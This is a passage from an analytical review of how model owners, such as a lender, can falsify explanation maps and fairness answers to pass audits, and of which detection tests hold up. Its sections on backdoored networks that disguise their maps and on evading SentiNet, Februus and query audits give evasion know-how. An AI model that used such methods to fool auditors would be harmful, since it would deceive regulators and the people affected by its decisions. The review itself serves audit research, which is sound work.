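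Other manipulations only have to last as long as the audit. A lender can draw a new biased sample in a few minutes whenever a regulator asks for one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a platform can also change its model after a one-time audit. If the auditor sees only the prediction service, the lender could connect the manipulated model for a week, then remove it and avoid nearly all the upkeep.

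### How many people have to know

Heo and colleagues motivate their attack with the example of a lazy developer who finds a bias and hides it instead of fixing it. One person working alone could also choose a biased reference sample or a convenient surrogate. A permanent detector is harder to keep secret because it adds a second model and a switch to the live service, where any engineer who maintains it might find them.

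The risk grows with the number of people and the length of time. If each of $k$ people independently has a probability $q$ of reporting the manipulation in any year, the chance that at least one reports it within $t$ years is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{kt}$$

With an invented $q$ of 2%, the chance of exposure over five years is 10% if one person knows the secret and 64% if ten people do. Real colleagues don't act independently, because they share an employer and may all fear losing their jobs. The calculation gives a reason to prefer manipulations that few people know about, but it isn't evidence of how often insiders report them.

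Logs and code could also reveal manipulation, but some of this evidence would look innocent. Piland and colleagues used the same training objective for honest and false maps, changing only the target image. An investigator reading the code would see a legitimate method for training a network to focus on the right part of an eye, and would have to examine the target to find the deception. Similarly, a file showing that a lender ran Fairlearn might suggest that the lender was trying to be fair, whereas a detector trained to recognise LIME's queries is much harder to justify.

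### What the auditor spends

The auditor, too, needs little compute to run an explainer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on tabular data and reports how long each took to explain a full test set. Gradient times input took less than 0.1 seconds, integrated gradients 2 seconds, LIME 15 seconds and SHAP 33 seconds.

Checking whether the maps are true takes longer. One method is to delete the features that a map ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. If the fall is small, the map may have missed the features that matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, 200 retraining runs took about seven hours on one A100 processor, or $14 at the same assumed price. But the auditor needs the training data, and repeating the test on a large image network would cost far more. Anders and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours to project maps onto the data manifold for CIFAR-10 alone, though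 they used older processors than the one that produced the SHAM networks.

An auditor with only query access may be limited by the number of queries required. LIME uses 5,000 queries per explanation by default, so explaining decisions for 1,000 applicants takes five million queries, which a lender could slow down or charge for. Baniecki and Biecek say a single customer would need an impractically large number of queries to detect that a remote service is fabricating its explanations.

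Labelled data could easily cost more than any of this computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an auditor who compared a platform's answers with 100 to 5,000 private cases with known answers. The platform falsified its answers to hide a gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. With enough cases, the auditor could prevent this on the easy task of recognising whether a celebrity is smiling. In the other three experiments, the platform could still hide part of the gap. If collecting and checking each case cost $10, 5,000 cases would cost $50,000. For loans, the auditor might also have to wait years to learn who repaid.

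### The price of making the model fair

The lender could instead make its model fair, which takes little more skill or computing than cheating because the engineering is almost the same. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues took four standard methods for repairing unfair models and used them to falsify answers. A company that applies such a method to its training data gets a fairer model for all its customers, while one that applies it only to the auditor's cases shows the auditor fair answers and still gives customers the unfair ones. The main drawback of making the model fair is any accuracy the lender loses on real decisions.

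The surrogates of Aïvodji and colleagues give an upper limit on that loss. A fair-looking surrogate is a working model, so the lender could use it to make the decisions. If it agrees with the original model on 92% of cases, switching would change 8% of decisions and could lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. The actual loss would be smaller because some changes would correct mistakes. The table applies this calculation to logistic-regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the models they explained. The last column assumes that the original model is as accurate on the changed cases as on the rest.

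| Data | Accuracy of the original model | Largest possible loss (points) | Loss if the changed cases are typical (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 85% | 8 | 5.6 |
| Marketing | 91% | 4 | 3.3 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68% | 19 | 6.8 |
| Default Credit | 81% | 10 | 6.2 |

These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a lender would lose by repairing its model instead of falsifying the explanations. Some of the disagreement comes from replacing a complex model with a simple one, which a lender wouldn't have to do. A careful repair would also change the decisions the model is least certain about. The earlier lender, with equal numbers of men and women and an approval gap of 0.20, has to change at least 7.5% of its decisions to cut the gap to 0.05. If the model is right for only 55% of those borderline applicants, reversing its decisions lowers that share to 45%, and overall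 accuracy falls by 0.75 points. That is less than the 1.6 points that Heo and colleagues lost on average by falsifying maps. However, the law may not allow the lender to set different thresholds for men and women, and other repairs could reduce accuracy more, as dropping the sensitive feature did for Dimanov and colleagues.

Even a small loss of accuracy costs more than the computing. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a year and loses $1,000 on each wrong decision. A repair that lowers accuracy by 0.75 points would cost $75,000 a year. Fine-tuning the model to hide gender would cost $220,000 to $580,000 a year if accuracy fell by the 2.2 to 5.8 points that Dimanov and colleagues measured. An attack that leaves the real decisions unchanged, such as a surrogate or a biased sample, would cost this lender much less, because two weeks of an engineer's time, or $8,000 at $100 an hour,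 would probably be enough to adapt a published one.

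## Traces left in the model's behaviour and weights

A manipulation that takes little effort is still risky if an auditor can find traces of it. The tests on submitted samples check the data for traces. If the manipulator has changed the model instead, the auditor has to examine how the model behaves on chosen inputs, or inspect its weights and code.

### Removing the features that a map ranks highest

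If an attribution map is accurate, removing the features it ranks highest should change the prediction more than removing features at random. To check this, an auditor needs the maps and query access to a model that returns scores. Heo and colleagues measured the effect with the area over the perturbation curve, averaged over many images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

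Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after the first $k$ of $L$ removals. A higher value means the ranking put the important regions nearer the top.

One test used a DenseNet121 fine-tuned to demote the top pixels in its Grad-CAM maps. Over 10,000 images, removing pixels in the order of the original maps affected the original and manipulated networks almost equally, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of each picture. Removing pixels in the order of the false maps did less damage than removing them in random order. An auditor could make this last comparison without the original network.

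This manipulation is easy to detect because it pushes the most important pixels down the ranking, so the test removes them late. A false map that put moderately important pixels first might still do better than a random order. Heo and colleagues report this test for only one of their 24 networks, and only as an average. Their results don't show how often an unmanipulated network's maps would fail it.

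Piland and colleagues chose not to run removal tests on their false maps. They argue that such tests measure how an explanation responds to altered pixels, whereas their manipulation changes the model's activations and preserves its predictions on natural images. They wanted to compare how far different explainers' maps moved, which a removal test would not measure. But their argument doesn't show that removal tests miss false maps, and the DenseNet result suggests that the tests can catch some.

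A more serious weakness is that removing features creates unrealistic inputs, and a manipulator may control the model's outputs on those. In the lender's tax trick, the test would confirm the false map. The manipulated weights on gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Setting the woman's gender to zero changes her score by 0.9, while setting her income to zero changes it by about 200, because she would then be paying tax on no income.

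Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, found the same weakness in experiments. They rebuilt ten models that Slack and colleagues had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. Each model used only a sensitive feature for real decisions. They then used two standard measures to compare a correct explanation, which named that feature, with false ones that named an unrelated feature. PGI is the change in the model's output when the auditor disturbs the highest-ranked features, and PGU is the change when the auditor disturbs the lowest-ranked ones. PGI failed to put the correct explanation first for three of the ten models and PGU for seven, so together they did little better than guessing.

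Rawal and colleagues explain that this happens because LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on synthetic inputs, and explanations that fit such outputs well also score well on measures like PGI. A model that fools LIME can therefore fool these measures too.

### Testing a map on real cases only

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that makes no synthetic queries. For each case, it takes the features that the map ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar in those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision from the model's decisions on those neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions. An auditor needs only the maps and the recorded decisions, so AXE requires less access than a removal test.

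| Data | Models | PGI failures | PGU failures | AXE, correct explanation | AXE, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 |

AXE put the correct explanation first every time. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and reports the same result.

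AXE would also detect the tax trick. If scaled incomes lie between −1 and 1 and the lender approves anyone with a probability above 0.5, gender alone determines every decision. A map that ranks gender first scores 1.0, while one that ranks income first scores about 0.5 if men and women are equally numerous and have similar incomes. The trick changes no real decisions, so it can't change these scores.

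A title of Mr or Ms predicts the decisions exactly as well as gender does, so an attribution map that highlights title would also score 1.0 on the test. A manipulator who knows the test can use a closely correlated feature like this as cover. Rawal and colleagues tested only the cover features from the original attack, most of which were unrelated to the sensitive feature. Their models also based each decision on a single feature, which makes the correct explanation unusually easy to recognise.

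A low AXE score isn't proof of tampering. For one prediction by an unmanipulated diabetes network, AXE gave SHAP's explanation 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the input gradient 0.4. An auditor who treated 0.4 as evidence of fraud would have wrongly accused an owner who had only used a poor explainer.

### Comparing several explainers

A manipulator who trains a model to fool one explainer may leave others unaffected. An auditor who has the weights can run several explainers on the same case and look for contradictions. An auditor with only query access is mostly limited to LIME and SHAP.

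Heo and colleagues tested how far each of their manipulations carried over to the other explainers. The table gives the results for the networks they trained to highlight a frame around the picture. Each figure is the share of 10,000 maps that came close enough to the frame to count as fooled. All three explainers worked at a late layer.

| Network | Trained against | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Gradient fooled |
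|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89% | 6% | 0% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 1% | 88% | 67% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42% | 83% | 81% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0% | 92% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 36% | 27% | 88% |

An auditor who compared Grad-CAM with LRP on the first network would usually see them disagree. Only 6% of the LRP maps reached the frame, though the other 94% may still have changed in some other way. Other manipulations carried over almost completely from one method to the other. When Heo and colleagues swapped VGG19's elephant and fire-truck maps using LRP, the Grad-CAM maps were also swapped on 96.5% of the test collages, so both methods would have highlighted the same wrong object.

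*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes combining explainers as a defence, but warns that attacks on the weights carry over to all the explainers it considers. The table shows that this warning is too pessimistic, at least when the manipulator trains against only one explainer.

Explainers often disagree about models that nobody has manipulated, which is a bigger problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six explainers on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of model. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, data scientists either resolved the disagreement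 arbitrarily, such as by trusting a favourite explainer, or had no way to resolve it.

These percentages describe people's experience, so they aren't false-alarm rates. To get one, an auditor would have to measure disagreement on many honest models of the same type. Krishna and colleagues offer several measures, the simplest of which is feature agreement:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

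If two explainers each picked five fields at random from a form with 20, they would share 1.25 fields on average, an agreement of 0.25. A real pair with an agreement of 0.4 would be only a little better than chance, but that could be normal for the model. Some disagreements also arise without falsification, for example when ordinary training leaves a flat spot that affects the gradient but not integrated gradients.

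An adaptive manipulator can make the explainers agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets the developer control how much explainers disagree. The method is meant for honest use, but a manipulator could use the same idea to make several false maps consistent. Dimanov and colleagues lowered a sensitive feature's rank in six explainers, even though their penalty targeted only gradients. Agreement or disagreement between explainers is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has been manipulated.

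### Disturbing or comparing the weights

Adding random noise to the weights did not expose the manipulated ResNet50 that Heo and colleagues tested. The idea was that a forgery might depend on finely tuned weights, so a little noise would break it but leave an unmanipulated network's maps intact. It came from research on adversarial inputs, which small disturbances can sometimes reveal. The ResNet50's false maps survived the noise, and its accuracy fell at about the same rate as the original network's. The test needs full access to the weights, and it revealed no usable trace even though the manipulator had made no effort to resist it. Only one network was tested, but the result gives auditors little reason to use this method.

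Comparing the weights with those of an earlier version is more promising. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, found that falsifying both predictions and maps changed a network's weights more than an ordinary backdoor did. They suggest weight comparison as a direction for research but have not tested it as a detector. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 manipulated networks with their originals, layer by layer. The main weights changed less in networks with batch normalisation, where the normalisation layers absorbed part of the manipulation.

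Ordinary retraining also changes weights, so the size of a change can't show whether the retraining was meant to falsify explanations. Measuring the change requires the original model, which an auditor may be able to get if the owner started from a public network, as Heo and colleagues did. Running the same explainer on both networks would then be simpler and more informative than comparing weights, because it would show which maps had changed.

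### Probing away from real data

Large falsified slopes can make a model's score change sharply on inputs that no real person would submit. In the loan example, a small error in the tax field is enough to reverse a decision. An auditor with query access could make small changes that break known rules in the data and look for large changes in the score. A large change would show that the model is unreliable on such inputs and that its gradient map may depend on them, but not that anyone intended this.

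Bordt and colleagues found that most of a normal network's gradient can already point off the data manifold, so its output also changes when inputs move off the manifold. The off-manifold share of the gradient therefore does little to distinguish a manipulated network from a normal one. The absolute size of the change in output may be more useful, but it depends on how each feature is scaled and how the network was trained.

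Nobody seems to have measured how often a general test of this kind would wrongly flag an honest owner's model as manipulated. The closest evidence comes from the neighbour test of Carmichael and Scheirer, which covered only three unmanipulated models per explainer.

Besides using a smaller multiplier or flattening the model's response to gender, a manipulator could avoid a large reaction by adding a ripple such as $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to the score. The ripple's slope can be as high as 10, but it never changes the score by more than 0.02, so an auditor who changes $x$ by 0.1 would see almost no effect from it.

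An auditor with access to the gradients could compare the change the slope implies with the actual change. At a slope of 10, a step of 0.1 should produce a change of 1, which is fifty times as much as the ripple can produce. But slopes in unmanipulated networks can also differ sharply between nearby inputs, so the auditor would also need to test how often this comparison raises false alarms.

### Reading the code and architecture

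Some manipulations leave obvious traces in the model's structure. Viering and colleagues built four versions of VGG16 that produce false Grad-CAM maps. Each version has one extra feature map in the last convolutional layer, which normally has 512. The values in this extra map, and the gradients through it, are large enough that it dominates the explanation.

The simplest version gives the extra map a value of 100 everywhere and connects it to the next layer with weights of 100. To cancel the effect on the prediction, the formula lowers each of the next layer's biases by $100 \times 100 \times 49 = 490{,}000$, where 49 is the number of positions in the map after pooling. Anyone who listed the network's largest parameters would notice that change. The second version works similarly but shows a fixed smiley.

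Both versions produce the same map for every image, and an auditor could also notice this without the weights. The third version adds a small random network as a side branch, so the map differs for each image. A second branch sends the extra map's values through a function that repeatedly climbs to 0.01 and drops back to zero. The prediction scores therefore change by at most 0.01, but the function's slope is 100. The fourth version uses the same structure and shows a false map only when the image contains a smiley sticker.

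Viering and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who draws the architecture or reads the code could easily discover the changes. They suggest two ways to hide the changes but tested neither. A manipulator could remove redundant weights from an ordinary network and use the freed capacity for the manipulation, or train an ordinary network to imitate the manipulated one. Fine-tuning already falsifies maps without changing the architecture, so a manipulator who accepts a small loss of accuracy can avoid leaving a trace in the code.

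Inspection can also raise false suspicions, since engineers add side branches and custom layers for many legitimate reasons, though a bias of −490,000 would be harder to justify.

### False maps that need a trigger

Every test so far works only if the auditor's cases reveal the forgery. A backdoor hides the forgery unless an input contains a secret mark, called a trigger. Noppel and colleagues fine-tuned a small image network, ResNet20, on a mixture of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and copies with a trigger, a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. Their loss combined the usual penalty for wrong labels with a penalty for explanation maps that differed from a target, and they chose the labels and targets separately for images with and without the trigger.

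The attacks are of three kinds. The first changes only the map. A red-herring attack changes the prediction to a class the attacker chose and shows a false map to distract the analyst. A full-disguise attack also changes the prediction but keeps the map that the image would have had without the trigger. The original network's accuracy was 91.9%. The ranges cover the input gradient, Grad-CAM and a method related to LRP.

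| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Effect with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| False map only | 90.9–91.8% | 81.6–89.3% still classified correctly |
| Red herring | 91.0–92.0% | 99.6–100% given the attacker's class |
| Full disguise | 90.9–91.9% | 99.8–100% given the attacker's class |

An auditor who tests ordinary images would see accuracy at most one point below the original network's, and maps that mostly resemble the original's. Guessing the trigger is impractical. Even an auditor who knew it was a four-by-four patch of black and white pixels would have about 55 million combinations of pattern and position to search.

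The method also worked on a detector of malicious Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten rarely used web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. With the trigger, the detector classed every malicious app as harmless, and the ten top-ranked features were almost always the ten harmless ones the attacker had chosen. Without the trigger, its F1 score was nearly unchanged, at 0.672 compared with 0.679. But the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 66% to 57%, so an auditor who checked only the F1 score would miss this drop.

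Some security tools use attribution maps to find triggers, so an attacker who controls the map can mislead them. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean images to see whether it changes their predictions. In Noppel and colleagues' experiments, a classifier using SentiNet's measurements recognised ordinary backdoor triggers at least 97% of the time. Against full disguise it was right at most 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Februus paints over the highlighted region instead. It cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7%, but full disguise still succeeded every time.

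Detection methods that don't use explanation maps can also fail. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) notes that some detectors look for unusual patterns in the model's outputs on triggered inputs, and that adaptive attacks can easily suppress these patterns. Other methods try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small mark that changes many predictions, so they can't find a trigger that changes only the map.

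Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several explainers, because the false maps they produced for one explainer usually didn't carry over to another. They also point out that an attacker could train against several at once, though they didn't test this.

### Removing the learned normalisation

The defence of Kadir and colleagues drops the values that the model's batch-normalisation layers learned in training. This removes the forgery without identifying the trigger. The next table shows how well the defence worked against the two attacks that change predictions. The second dataset consists of German traffic signs.

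| Data and attack | Explainer attacked | Success before | Success after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, red herring | Input gradient | 100% | 4% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, red herring | Grad-CAM | 100% | 1% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, full disguise | Input gradient | 100% | 3% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, full disguise | Grad-CAM | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Traffic signs, red herring | Input gradient | 100% | 0% | 95% |
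| Traffic signs, red herring | Grad-CAM | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, full disguise | Input gradient | 100% | 57% | 25% |
| Traffic signs, full disguise | Grad-CAM | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The defence works well for Grad-CAM but is unreliable for the input gradient. It also repaired the Grad-CAM maps in the attack that changes only the explanation, reducing their mean squared error on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.05. When that attack targeted the input gradient on traffic signs, the defence lowered accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10%. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of gradient explanations, but this can't be the whole reason, because the predictions got worse too.

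An auditor with the weights could use this defence as a test by checking whether it changes a suspicious image's prediction or map. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without a trigger stayed at about 91%, so a large change might be a useful warning. But Kadir and colleagues didn't measure how often the defence changed the results for individual clean images, or try it on unmanipulated networks. The auditor also needs a triggered image to see the difference, and a lender that controls the trigger can keep such images out of the audit.

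Red-herring and full-disguise attacks still succeeded 100% of the time in networks without batch normalisation layers. Kadir and colleagues reply that removing or bypassing these layers during an attack can reduce accuracy on clean data enough to reveal the attack. That may be true of a network that originally had them, but it doesn't rule out an attack on one designed without them, such as the original VGG networks.

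### Which tests have faced an adaptive manipulator

Lafargue and colleagues tried their sample tests against owners who knew every test in advance. The table, ordered roughly from least access to most, shows that few tests of models have been tried under comparable conditions.

| Test | Access needed | Tried against an adaptive manipulator? |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | Maps and recorded decisions on real cases | No |
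| Removing top-ranked features | Maps and queries that return scores | No, but related measures failed half their checks on models built to fool LIME and SHAP |
| Sensitivity away from real data | Queries that return scores | No |
| Disagreement between explainers | Queries for LIME and SHAP, weights for most others | Not as a test, but some manipulations falsify several explainers |
| Noise in the weights | Weights | No, and it found no trace even without adaptation |
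| Code and architecture | Code and weights | No, but fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged |
| SentiNet and Februus | Weights and the triggered input | Yes, and full disguise defeated both |
| Removing learned normalisation | Weights and the triggered input | Partly, since attacks also work on networks without batch normalisation |
| Comparing weights | Weights of the manipulated and original models | No |

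## Whether the costs deter or expose manipulation

A lender that cares only about money will falsify its explanations if that costs less than $H$, the loss from making its model fair. The cost of falsifying splits into lost accuracy $A$, effort $E$, and the penalty $P$ times the chance $p$ of having to pay it, so cheating pays when

$$H > A + E + pP$$

The following example again assumes 10,000 applications a year, a $1,000 loss on each wrong decision, and $8,000 to adapt a published attack. A fair model would be 0.75 percentage points less accurate, so $H$ is $75,000 a year. The penalties are also assumed. The lender could show the auditor a surrogate or a separate fair model without losing any accuracy. Adding a facade network would lose 0.5 points, and fine-tuning the lender's model would lose 2.2 points. The last two columns show the highest chance of a penalty at which cheating is still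 profitable.

| Method | Accuracy cost | Effort | Left to cover the expected penalty | Break-even chance, $500,000 penalty | Break-even chance, $7.5 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate or separate model | $0 | $8,000 | $67,000 | 13% | 0.9% |
| Facade | $50,000 | $8,000 | $17,000 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | $220,000 | $8,000 | Nothing | Never pays | Never pays |

Fine-tuning loses too much accuracy to be worthwhile, but the lender can choose a method that loses none. The effort required does not change the result here. Whether the surrogate is worthwhile depends on the expected penalty, $pP$. The result is also sensitive to $H$. If fairness reduced accuracy by 3 points instead of 0.75, the surrogate would be worthwhile at up to a 58% chance of a $500,000 penalty, and fine-tuning at up to 14%.

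The argument that these costs protect audits therefore depends on $pP$ being large. This requires four conditions: manipulation leaves traces, auditors have enough access to find them, the tests work against manipulators who know about the tests, and the penalties are large. If any of these conditions fails, $pP$ may be close to zero.

### Whether there is a trace to find

The best support for the first premise is that a model altered to fool an explainer usually changes in some other way too, for example in how it treats unrealistic inputs. Even very precise changes can leave evidence. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited models to reverse one chosen person's decision while leaving all the other predictions they checked unchanged. This worked for all but one person in their four validation sets. But it required very large models, including one with 24,000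 decision trees for the COMPAS data, and they note that such a large file can look implausible.

Repetition can also expose manipulation. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies audits that several parties carry out together, some of them dishonest. It reports that each fabricated result looks normal by itself, but a dishonest party has to keep adjusting its results to cancel the honest ones, and the sequence of results reveals the manipulation.

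The main objection is that the easiest manipulations don't change the model. If a lender keeps using its model but shows the auditor a different one, both may look normal. Only someone who can see both models will find the difference that reveals the manipulation.

### How much access auditors have

Chou and colleagues mapped 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models. The rules in every sector they covered require some documentation, but few guarantee more than that. The two American federal rules they list for credit scoring guarantee only documentation. In the European Union, the AI Act and data protection law also let authorities obtain the model and its training data on request or in some cases. The assumption that an auditor has this access is therefore plausible for a determined European regulator but weak for most other auditors.

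Many auditors will have to rely on queries. Three results on auditing fairness itself, without any explanations, show how far queries can take them.

#### What a limited number of answers can guarantee

Suppose the lender passes an audit and then changes its model, taking care to give the same answers on every case the auditor checked. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model can be. To widen the approval gap, the lender can approve men it had rejected and reject women it had approved. Let $N$ be the number of people in those two groups, $B$ the number of cases the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger gender group. Each check blocks at most one change, and each change widens the gap by at least $1/s_{\max}$, so the lender can always increase the gap by at least

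$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

In an example with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the audited model approves 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. It rejects 2,375 men and approves 2,375 women, so $N$, the sum, is 4,750. With 1,000 checks, the gap in approval rates can grow by (4,750 − 1,000)/5,000 = 0.75, from 0.05 to 0.80.

Even this assumes that the auditor checks only people whose decisions the lender would want to change. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 475 such people, and the gap could reach about 0.90. To keep the increase to 0.05, the auditor would need to check 4,500 such people, or about 9,500 people chosen at random from 10,000.

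These are worst cases. No lender wants to approve every man and reject every woman, and ordinary models can't change their answers so freely. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap could barely grow once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. A lender could get around this restriction with a lookup table that returns the stored answers for audited cases, and use the unfair model for everyone else. An auditor would find the table by reading the code, and would probably detect the gap by returning with new applicants. The bound is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single query audit, but a much weaker one against repeated audits.

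#### Why one source is not enough

The lender can also switch models during the audit. Regulators often query a company's model through an interface that the company builds for them, and the company can connect a fairer model to it. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only this interface cannot detect the switch. The company knows the queries and the fairness measure, so it can return answers that pass. Those answers can also be consistent with one another, because a fair model could have produced them. LIME or SHAP, run through the same interface, would correctly explain the fairer model instead of the one the company uses for its decisions.

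Their solution is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary customers receive. In the simplest version, the auditor already knows the model's real answers for a few of the test cases, called canaries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of catching a company that falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers:

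$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of canaries and $q$ is the chance that the company fails to recognise one. If the auditor tests 200 men and 200 women, the lender must falsify at least 0.15 × 200 = 30 answers to reduce its gap from 0.20 to 0.05.

| Canaries | Caught if the lender recognises none | Caught if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 32% |
| 30 | 90% | 68% |

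Small gaps are much easier to hide. Removing a gap of 0.01 takes two false answers, which 30 unrecognised canaries would detect only 14% of the time.

Real sources rarely match exactly. A public application form might not ask for gender, so the auditor has to guess it from first names. In the two-source study, such guesses were right 94.2% of the time. At that rate, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor should flag a company only if there are clearly more. The study reports a 70% chance of detecting a company that had turned 32% of women's unfavourable answers into favourable ones, with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The study's own formula gives almost certain detection for these numbers, so the reported 70% may be too low. For the lender's 30 false answers in 400, the formula gives about an 80% chance of detection, with no more than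 5% of honest lenders wrongly flagged.

The method fails if the company can influence the second source or the estimate of how well the two sources match. If the lender persuaded the auditor that the matching was only 88% accurate, the 16 or so mismatches that its false answers produce would look like ordinary matching errors.

#### What the auditor knows privately

An auditor without a second source may still know the right answers, such as who eventually repaid a loan. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this kind of private labelled data in their 2025 work on prior knowledge, treating an unusually high number of wrong answers as a sign of falsification.

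In their simulations, platforms could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The lender's case shows why. Suppose its model is wrong on 100 of the 400 test cases, and its 30 false answers are on borderline applicants, for whom the model is right 55% of the time. About 16 or 17 right answers become wrong and 13 or 14 wrong ones become right, so the total rises to roughly 103 errors, a smaller change than the 9 or so expected from chance alone. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the test has no power if the outcomes in the auditor's data already satisfy the fairness rule.

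In lending, knowing what explanations real customers received is much more useful than knowing what explanations they should have received. Customers can supply the ones they received, but someone has to collect them before the lender knows which cases the auditor will use.

### Whether tests survive adaptation

Most tests for falsified explanations have never been evaluated against a manipulator who tried to evade them. The best support for the third premise comes from a method by Godinot and colleagues, which assumes the company knows the whole procedure. The company labels a list of cases much longer than the auditor needs. The auditor then reads entries from the list using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which entries are read. A variant of the technique lets the auditor confirm that the company hasn't changed the list in the meantime.

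The company can no longer keep its changes to a minimum, because it doesn't know which cases count. Godinot and colleagues prove that it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it more likely to be caught by canaries.

But a lender with a fair substitute model could use it to label the entire list with almost no extra effort. Hiding the selection would achieve little without the canaries, and the lender might recognise those if they came from its own customers. The method checks predictions, so it would protect LIME or SHAP only if the long list already contained the artificial inputs those explainers use. It would not protect against a false gradient map that the owner computes itself.

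### How large the penalties are

The most relevant penalty in European law is in Article 99(5) of the EU AI Act (*Chapter XII*), which has applied since 2 August 2025. Anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or, for a company, up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, were originally due to apply later, from 2 August 2026.

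Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) covers, amended the Act. The limits in Article 99(5) seem unchanged, since they are the same in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces what appears to be the amended text.

A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could thus be fined up to €100 million, and a small lender with a turnover of €50 million up to €500,000. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the lender's maximum fine is the smaller penalty in the table. Suppose the auditor has ten canaries that the lender doesn't recognise, and half of all detections lead to the full fine. The lender then has a 27% chance of paying, about twice the 13% at which cheating stops being worthwhile. If the lender recognises half the canaries, the chance falls to 16%, just above that threshold.

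But these are maximum fines. If the authority imposed a tenth of the maximum, the small lender would pay $50,000, and cheating would be profitable even if the authority caught it every time. The provision also covers only replies to official requests, so it wouldn't apply to a false map in a letter to a rejected customer. Compensation, discrimination penalties and damage to the lender's reputation could make the total penalty much larger, but they are hard to predict.

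A fine also requires someone to act on the evidence. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which other institutions have to understand and use. An authority would have to show that the lender's explanation was misleading, and a lender that had used a standard explainer correctly would have a good defence.

### Choosing a convenient explanation instead

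The most serious objection to the whole argument is that an owner may not need to falsify anything. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a rejection to a customer who may sue. The bank can choose the explainer, its settings, the exact model and often the reference data. Different choices give different explanations, and there is usually no true explanation to compare them with.

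They show this on several standard datasets. For one person in the Adult income data, four explainers gave clearly different attributions for the same prediction by the same model. On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In another example, changing only SHAP's reference data, from everyone to the person's own group, moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

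Comparing a rejected woman only with other women would suit the lender, because SHAP would then give gender a score of zero. A lender that secretly picked an all-female sample would be cheating, but it could also pick one openly and argue that similar applicants are the proper comparison.

The lender can make many such choices and keep the best result. Suppose it tries 20 defensible combinations of explainer and settings, and each has a 10% chance of ranking gender low. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one does so would be 88%. The true figure would be lower because real explainers share many calculations. Still, the search takes only a few hours of computing and leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. In the inequality, $A$ and $p$ are close to zero and $E$ is tiny, so the lender gains from selection whenever honesty would cost it a noticeable amount.

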